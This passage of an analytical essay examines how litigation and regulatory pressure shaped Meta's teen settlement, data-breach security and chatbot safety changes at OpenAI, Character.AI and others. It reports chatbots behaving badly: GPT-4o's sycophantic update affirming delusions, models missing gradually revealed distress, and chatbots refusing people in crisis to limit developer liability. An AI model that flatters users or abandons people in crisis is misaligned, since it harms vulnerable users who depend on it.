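| Tesla | 2016 | $243 million verdict, 2025 | Stronger alerts, 2023 | A federal investigation |
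| Meta | 2021 | From 2026 | Teen accounts, 2024; time limits, 2026 | Suits by 2023, then a trial |

For Omegle, the date is when A.M. first came into contact with her abuser, and for Meta it is when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. In each row, the main change came after someone had sued or a regulator had stepped in. This is partly because a company that quietly drops a dangerous feature for fear of a lawsuit never becomes a famous defendant, so these cases cannot show how often the threat alone leads to a change.

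It is also unclear whether fixes like Meta's 2024 changes work. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and several research and advocacy groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers in 2025 and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. A company under legal pressure has a reason to announce safety tools, but it needs another reason to make sure they help. The new auditor may provide one, although Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026) that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher, pointed out that the settlement does not address endless scrolling.

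Meta campaigned for its rivals to join the agreement even though that would cost it another $5 billion. It argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another." That argument is self-serving but probably true, and it is a reason a company may resist a fix that its competitors don't have to make. The agreement allows for new competitors that attract teenagers but excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots, so a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can switch to a chatbot.

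### Why the states could demand so much more

The guaranteed payments come to less than $600 for each of the about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, while K.G.M. won $6 million. The states got far more in total because they could claim on behalf of a whole population, most of whom would never sue, and because consumer law let them count misleading statements without proving how Instagram had affected any particular teenager.

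This method works poorly for rare chatbot harms. If a chatbot contributes to 100 deaths a year and every family wins $6 million, as K.G.M. did, the developer pays $600 million, or $54 million if only nine families are paid. A death is far worse than hours lost to scrolling, but there are too few deaths for a penalty per victim to add up to billions.

States could still reach a large sum by counting the people whom a developer misled about safety, as the eight states suing OpenAI may try to do. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue agreed to pay 8.5% of one year's revenue, spread over ten years. That would be $170 million a year, well above the $100 million cost of the fix. But the sum would depend on how many people had read the company's promises, so a fix that halved the number of deaths would not halve the payment.

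The design terms may therefore matter more than the money. A settlement with a chatbot developer could require staff to review conversations flagged for self-harm, or an auditor to test how a model behaves after weeks of messages. Lawyers for the states would have to know which fixes work, and that is harder to learn for a rare failure in a private conversation than for an app that teenagers use too long. Private suits can help because they bring out transcripts and internal documents. King expects AI developers to have less time than social media companies had, and told Bansal and Hendrix that the developers won't get "5-7 years to drag out" a strategy for young users.

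### Rules without a legislature

The settlement lets attorneys general and a company set rules for millions of people who took no part in the talks. Critics quoted by Calvert call this "regulatory capture via litigation" and say that some of the terms would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. For example, a federal appeals court held in September 2025 that California probably could not make platforms hide like counts from minors, and eleven months later Meta agreed to hide them.

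The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects most to the age checks. Adults who never use the teenage settings must still let Meta estimate their age. The agreement limits how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult, but it sets no limit on the reverse error. EFF also fears that a state could cite Meta's promise to keep unsuitable material from teenagers when pressing it to remove posts about abortion medication or sexual health. Meta would then lack the free speech defense it would have against a new law.

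Defenders of the deal can reply that legislatures did act, since the states sued under existing consumer and privacy laws. The attorneys general came from both parties, most of them are elected, and Meta could afford to keep fighting. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), both sides told the court that the judgment was fair. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, after a hearing where she pressed the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

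That reply is convincing on notifications and false statements, where Meta mostly gave up its own freedom to run its business. It is weaker on age checks and content, because what Meta gave up there belonged partly to its users. A defendant facing a $200 billion claim may also concede points it would have won, and one day gave users little time to object.

The objection would be stronger against a chatbot developer, because nearly every fix changes what the chatbot writes. A settlement that listed forbidden subjects could stop a chatbot from talking honestly with a frightened teenager about suicide. Requiring testing, trained reviewers and published results would intrude less on speech and might also be more useful.

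### Data breaches

Suits over stolen personal data have a longer record. Millions of people may each suffer a small loss, as in the social media cases, but security experts usually know what the company should have done.

Sasha Romanosky, David Hoffman and Alessandro Acquisti studied more than 200 federal suits in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014). The odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and six times lower when the company offered them free credit monitoring. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, but if the offer itself prevents suits, it is a cheap way to reduce liability without making the data safer. In a 2016 study, Romanosky estimated that a typical cyber incident cost a company under $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue, and concluded that firms had little financial reason to spend more on security.

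The largest cases can cost companies more. In 2017 intruders took data on 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, which had failed to install a security update released two months earlier. Equifax settled in 2019 for at least $575 million, about 17% of a year's revenue, and promised to spend $1 billion on security over five years. T-Mobile agreed in July 2022 to pay $350 million over an earlier breach, less than 0.5% of its revenue, and to spend another $150 million on security. Four months later, someone began copying the data of 37 million more of its customers. The second breach doesn't prove that the settlement was useless, because security spending takes time to work, but it shows that a promise to spend doesn't protect customers right away.

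No study seems to have isolated the effect of lawsuits on later breaches. The closest evidence concerns state laws that require companies to tell people about a breach. Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Acquisti found in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid the embarrassment, or the people they notified may have protected themselves.

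Tighter security can also do harm. In a 2019 study, Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann compared American hospitals before and after data breaches. After a breach, patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart tracing, and the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. This is probably because new security steps, such as extra logins, slowed the staff down.

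## What chatbot makers changed after they were sued

Chatbot makers have made changes much sooner after being sued than Snap, which kept its speed filter for five years after the first lawsuit over it. On the day in October 2024 that Megan Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced measures to stop sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after Adam Raine's parents sued. A change that follows a lawsuit may have another cause, so the table also lists other kinds of pressure.

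| Date | Lawsuits and other pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI acts against sexual dialogue with minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Users complain of flattery | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update |
| August 2025 | Reuters reveals Meta's chatbot rules; the Raines sue OpenAI on August 26 | OpenAI adds break reminders on August 4; Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
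| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction, tests crisis routing and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | OpenAI updates GPT-5; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
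| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI rolls out age prediction; Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters |
| February 2026 | The Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI retires GPT-4o and changes when it alerts police |
| March–April 2026 | A father sues Google over his son's suicide after using its chatbot, Gemini | Google adds a quicker route from Gemini to crisis hotlines |
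| May 2026 | More suits pending in San Francisco | OpenAI adds alerts to a trusted contact and notes about earlier warning signs |

Parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off its memory. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also describes alerts. If software detects that a teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and can contact the parents. Age prediction uses an account's history and usual hours of activity to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a selfie. Crisis routing sends sensitive messages to a model that reasons for longer before it replies, whichever model the user picked.

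### Changes that came before the Raines' suit

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and those ratings can favor agreement. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

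The Raines did not sue until four months after the withdrawal, so their suit can't explain it. Complaints from users and experts apparently prompted it within days, while a lawsuit might take years to have the same effect. But this fault was much easier to see than most failures in private conversations, because users could post ChatGPT's absurd compliments online.

OpenAI was also working on distress before the suit. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), the company announced break reminders and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency. It had already consulted more than 90 physicians. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the documentation for GPT-5, released that month, mentioned plans for better tests of how the model handles distress. Some version of the October update would probably have appeared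 even if the Raines had never sued.

OpenAI could still have had a legal motive for these early changes. *Garcia* had been in the courts since the previous October, and OpenAI's lawyers could see that a similar case against the company was possible.

### What the suit may have added

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which promised parental controls "soon." Edwards (2025), in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, noted that the post followed a New York Times report on the lawsuit. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised the controls within a month and said that work on them had begun earlier in the year. That is believable, because the 34 days between the suit and the launch were a short time to build linked accounts, a detection system and a team of reviewers.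 The suit probably sped up the launch and pushed the company to commit to a date, rather than starting the work.

The Raines had asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, and regular audits by an independent monitor. Within five months OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a way of estimating age. It is not known to have adopted the other two measures. OpenAI may have been responding selectively to the complaint, but lawmakers and state officials were also asking for parental controls and age checks.

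The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual power over OpenAI because they were reviewing its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In September 2025, during that review, they wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots. OpenAI says it consulted both of them about parental controls. They did not clear the plan until late October. Billions of dollars of investment depended on the restructuring, and an objection from either official could have delayed it, which was a far more immediate threat than a verdict several years away.

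The pressure from officials and the press came partly from the lawsuits, though, since reporters and senators knew about these families largely because they had sued. On September 16, Adam's father and Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about their sons, and OpenAI published *Building towards age prediction* (2025) the same day. The lawsuits may therefore have changed ChatGPT mainly through publicity, with expected damages playing a small part. If so, the effect may weaken as such cases become familiar, whereas damages would be just as large for later families.

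### Character.AI, Meta and the companies nobody had sued

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was the most drastic change any of these companies made. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then ended open-ended conversations by November 25. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons, according to the announcement quoted by Movieguide. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

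Each side had a reason to favor its own explanation. A defendant doesn't want to suggest that it changed a product because the plaintiffs were right, and a plaintiffs' lawyer benefits if people think lawsuits work. The dates give some support to the company's explanation. In the year after *Garcia* was filed, the company made only smaller changes. It announced the ban two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243, and one day after two senators proposed to outlaw AI companions for minors.

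Meta also changed its chatbot rules, though no family was then known to have sued it over a chatbot death. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid discussing romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers.

Reuters reported in January 2026 that, according to messages filed in New Mexico's child safety suit against Meta, the company's child safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024. One message said that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of choosing its evidence selectively. The staff's objections became public only because the state sued. If the messages are representative, Meta did little about its staff's concerns for well over a year, but responded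 to a news story with substantial changes within two weeks.

By early 2026 Anthropic had also added a classifier that triggers a banner with crisis resources when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. Anthropic's and Meta's conduct shows that companies can make these changes without being sued themselves. But both could have been learning from the lawsuits against their competitors, so their conduct doesn't show that companies would have acted without any threat of liability.

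No known internal document from the suits against OpenAI or Character.AI explains why either company made a particular change. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that treated contact with other people as competition for ChatGPT. The leaked paper is some evidence of the company's commercial aims, but it can't show why the company later changed its mind.

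### GPT-4o and the price of safety

OpenAI kept GPT-4o, the model that the Raines blamed, available for almost six months after they sued, while seven more plaintiffs took the company to court. This suggests that fear of damages did not dominate its decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested.

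OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though outside developers could still use it. OpenAI (2026) said it did this because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. If they all paid $20 a month, they would have brought in $24 million a year, slightly more than the $22.5 million that the developer in the earlier example would save in damages by halving its deaths. Revenue from even a small group of devoted customers can therefore exceed the expected liability for a rare harm. But OpenAI would have lost much less than $24 million, because most of those people probably kept their subscriptions.

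Crisis routing also met resistance. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" from users. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Turley had told employees the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. It also reported that a memo set a goal of raising daily use 5% by the end of the year. In January 2026 OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses."

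Some fixes don't drive users away. In 2026 OpenAI began storing brief notes about earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports no meaningful difference in how much people liked ChatGPT's ordinary replies with and without the notes. Developers should need much less legal pressure to make a fix like this, which affects only a few conversations, than to remove a personality that many customers enjoy.

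Nobody has published what the ban on minors cost Character.AI. The company said fewer than 10% of its users were under 18. If minors had brought in 10% of its revenue at the peak of $5.3 million a month, the ban would have cost about $530,000 a month, compared with losses of $8–9 million a month by August 2026. The true share was probably higher, since many minors lie about their age, but the company would have lost those users only if it caught them. Bot Mutiny relays that the company had started showing advertisements in mid-2025 and selling in-app purchases in early 2026, so it was seeking other revenue as it banned minors.

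### OpenAI's own results

In October 2025 OpenAI published several measures of how much its update had helped. The first two columns below give the share of difficult test conversations in which the model complied with OpenAI's rules, before and after the update. The third gives the estimated fall in noncompliant replies in real conversations. For the last column, clinicians compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

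| Subject | Complied before | Complied after | Fall in bad replies, real use | Fall in bad replies, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% | 42% |

The automated tests show the largest gains. On psychosis, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians saw a reduction of only 39%. The two comparisons used different conversations and different older models, so their results need not match. But the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the first version of GPT-5 used in the automated tests, and that should have made the improvement look bigger. A model that has learned a company's rules will do well on a test of those rules, even where clinicians have doubts. The clinicians also disagreed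 with one another about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. In October it reported over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide had improved by a further 50%. The two figures can't describe the same test, because a 95% rate can't rise by 50%. OpenAI gave no starting rate in May, so the rate could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

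### Independent tests

Outside researchers have also found progress. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites 15-turn simulations in which users hinted at suicide through culturally specific references, such as a plan to buy charcoal. GPT-5's replies referred to the risk 41.7% of the time, up from 8.3% for GPT-4o but still less than half.

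Peart and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, took on a harder problem by testing whether a chatbot notices trouble that a person reveals bit by bit while asking for help with something else. They worked with three mental health support workers from London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of severity. In each, a user sends 21 messages asking for help with everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and drops five hints, such as sleeping badly or avoiding friends. In one version all five hints come in the last message, and in the other they come one at a time, in every fifth message.

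Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the person's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower of the two standards in the other three. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026. Another AI model graded the final replies, and its grades closely matched those of a researcher who checked 80 of them.

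| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | At least suggested support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the hints were spread out, but the models did much worse. GPT-5.5 put the user's safety first in 31% of conversations when the hints came together and in under 1% when they were spread out. With spread-out hints, Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge any distress in 57% of conversations.

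ChatGPT may do better in practice than the 3% for GPT-5.5 suggests. The researchers used the models without the companies' instructions, reasoning, memory or safety filters, so they didn't test crisis routing or OpenAI's notes about earlier conversations. The standard was also demanding. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of help in most conversations, and a user who had only mentioned a poor appetite might find a firmer suggestion intrusive. The grader was a Claude model, which could have favored other Claude models, though the human check makes a large bias unlikely.

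None of the hints amounted to a plan to die, whereas OpenAI's May update focused on acute danger. Peart and colleagues suggest that blame may help explain this difference. A company can write a rule for an explicit suicidal message, test it and defend it later, but it is harder to specify in advance what a chatbot should do about five passing remarks. They also offer a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's guidelines require its models to stick more closely to what the user asked for. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

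The results don't correspond to which developers have been sued. OpenAI has faced many more of these suits than Anthropic, whose models did best, but the models from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek did about as badly as OpenAI's. Companies' priorities seem to explain more of the difference than lawsuits do, although a comparison of five developers can't establish this.

Much less is known about whether the product features work. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls in February 2026 but gave no numbers. A teenager must accept the parent's invitation and can later unlink the account, which sends the parent a notice. Soon after the launch, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around the controls in minutes by logging out and opening another account. An alert for messages about self-harm took about a day to reach him.

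ChatGPT's alert feature for adults, Trusted Contact, notifies someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that this person has to accept the role within a week. OpenAI aims to review alerts within an hour. The alert gives self-harm as the reason but includes no messages from the chat. This might have helped someone whose family was unaware of the danger, as the Raines say they were. But people have to sign up before a crisis, and those who have withdrawn from everyone they know seem least likely to do so.

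The largest remaining gap in public testing is long conversations. Peart and colleagues used 21 messages, while the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with their chatbots, far more than any public test has used.

### Refusing people in crisis

Some safeguards may protect the company better than the user. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have designed some chatbots to avoid people in crisis to limit liability. Such a chatbot will help someone who wants to feel less sad, but it answers a question about dying painlessly with a refusal or a standard hotline number. A teenager who has never told anyone about suicidal thoughts may take this as a rejection and not seek help again.

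Kaveladze and colleagues propose that chatbots respond to a crisis as trained teachers and clergy do. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, keep talking, and help the person choose a next step, perhaps by rehearsing a call to a hotline. They also propose legal protection for developers that follow agreed guidelines.

Seven of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing, and Microsoft Research supported the work. Microsoft would benefit from the legal protection the paper proposes. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The authors disclose all of this. The paper is a short argument with no experiment of its own and no internal evidence that fear of lawsuits produced the refusals. A developer might refuse because it doesn't trust its model to say the right thing.

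The argument is still persuasive, because developers face more legal risk when a chatbot keeps talking than when it refuses. If the user dies after a long conversation, the family has a transcript full of sentences to object to, whereas a transcript of a refusal ends with a hotline number. A policy of ending dangerous conversations would probably reduce the developer's legal bill even if it prevented ten deaths and led to twelve others among people who had nobody else to talk to. The Raines' request for conversations about suicide methods to end automatically would push developers toward such a policy.

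Saltz and Leibowicz found that companies differ in how their chatbots respond to messages about self-harm. Google's policy for Gemini was to send users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a message seemed likely to be about self-harm, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT to offer empathy and calming exercises along with a crisis hotline. They also cite research in which adolescents did better when a clinician introduced them to the next source of help than when they got an electronic referral. That ChatGPT keeps talking to these users suggests that liability has not pushed every developer to refuse such conversations, perhaps because customers dislike refusals.

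A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that Character.AI's ban could itself put some teenagers at risk of self-harm, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company phased in the ban and gave users lists of mental health resources. There is no public count of how many teenagers the ban hurt or helped.

### Whether companies avoid measuring harm

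A developer that counts its chatbot's failures creates evidence for plaintiffs. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI companies tell one another about suicide prevention. That could keep one company from learning about a fix another has already tested.

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against the worry that lawsuits discourage disclosure. Two months after the Raines sued, it published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional dependence. It had already admitted that testers' doubts about the April update were right and that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Any plaintiff can quote those admissions, but publishing can also help a defendant. The court in *Walters* gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to reduce errors, and a company that wants credit for an improvement needs numbers to demonstrate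 it.

But OpenAI chose which numbers to publish, and for replies that might have hurt people in distress, it gave only the percentage by which bad ones had fallen. Suppose 1.2 million people a week each receive one reply that could hurt them if it were bad. If 10% of those replies were bad before a 65% reduction, 42,000 a week are still bad. If 1% were, the number is 4,200. Either number is consistent with what OpenAI published. A jury would most want to see the unpublished rate of bad replies, and an insurer or researcher would need it too.

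Fear of lawsuits may be one reason for leaving it out, but it may also have been left out because such conversations are hard to detect reliably. Google, Meta and Character.AI are not known to have published even comparable figures on distress, so a rule that punished companies for their own statistics would most hurt the company that has disclosed the most.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to alert police

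On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the messages and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent threat. It later found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

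OpenAI's decision not to report the account followed its published policy, which let staff tell the police about imminent threats of serious harm to others. Staff did not refer users who threatened only themselves, to protect their privacy. After the newspaper's report, Canadian ministers summoned the company's representatives. Within days OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria for referral and would have reported the account under the new ones. The family of a wounded girl sued in March, after the policy had changed, so here too publicity and government pressure worked faster than a claim for damages.

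American courts generally don't require people to warn others about a stranger's plans, but they make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI can argue that it isn't anyone's therapist and that the user named no victim in the messages. The families can reply that OpenAI's staff had read the messages and thought them dangerous enough to close the account. Canadian courts would apply their own law and might decide differently.

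A low threshold for reporting users to the police would also cause harm. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and two of those users would later attack someone. If it reported all 5,000, the police would have to investigate 4,998 people who were writing fiction, venting or fantasizing, and some of those visits could end badly. Users who expected to be reported might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have calmed them down. If the company reported only the 50 most alarming users, it might miss both attackers.

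Liability could make this worse if it depended on what employees had read. A company could then protect itself by reporting every doubtful case, leaving the police to sort through them, or by having fewer people read flagged conversations. The second option is cheaper and harder for outsiders to notice. Holding companies liable for dangers they should have known about would discourage them from cutting review only if courts could decide how much review is reasonable for a service with a billion users.
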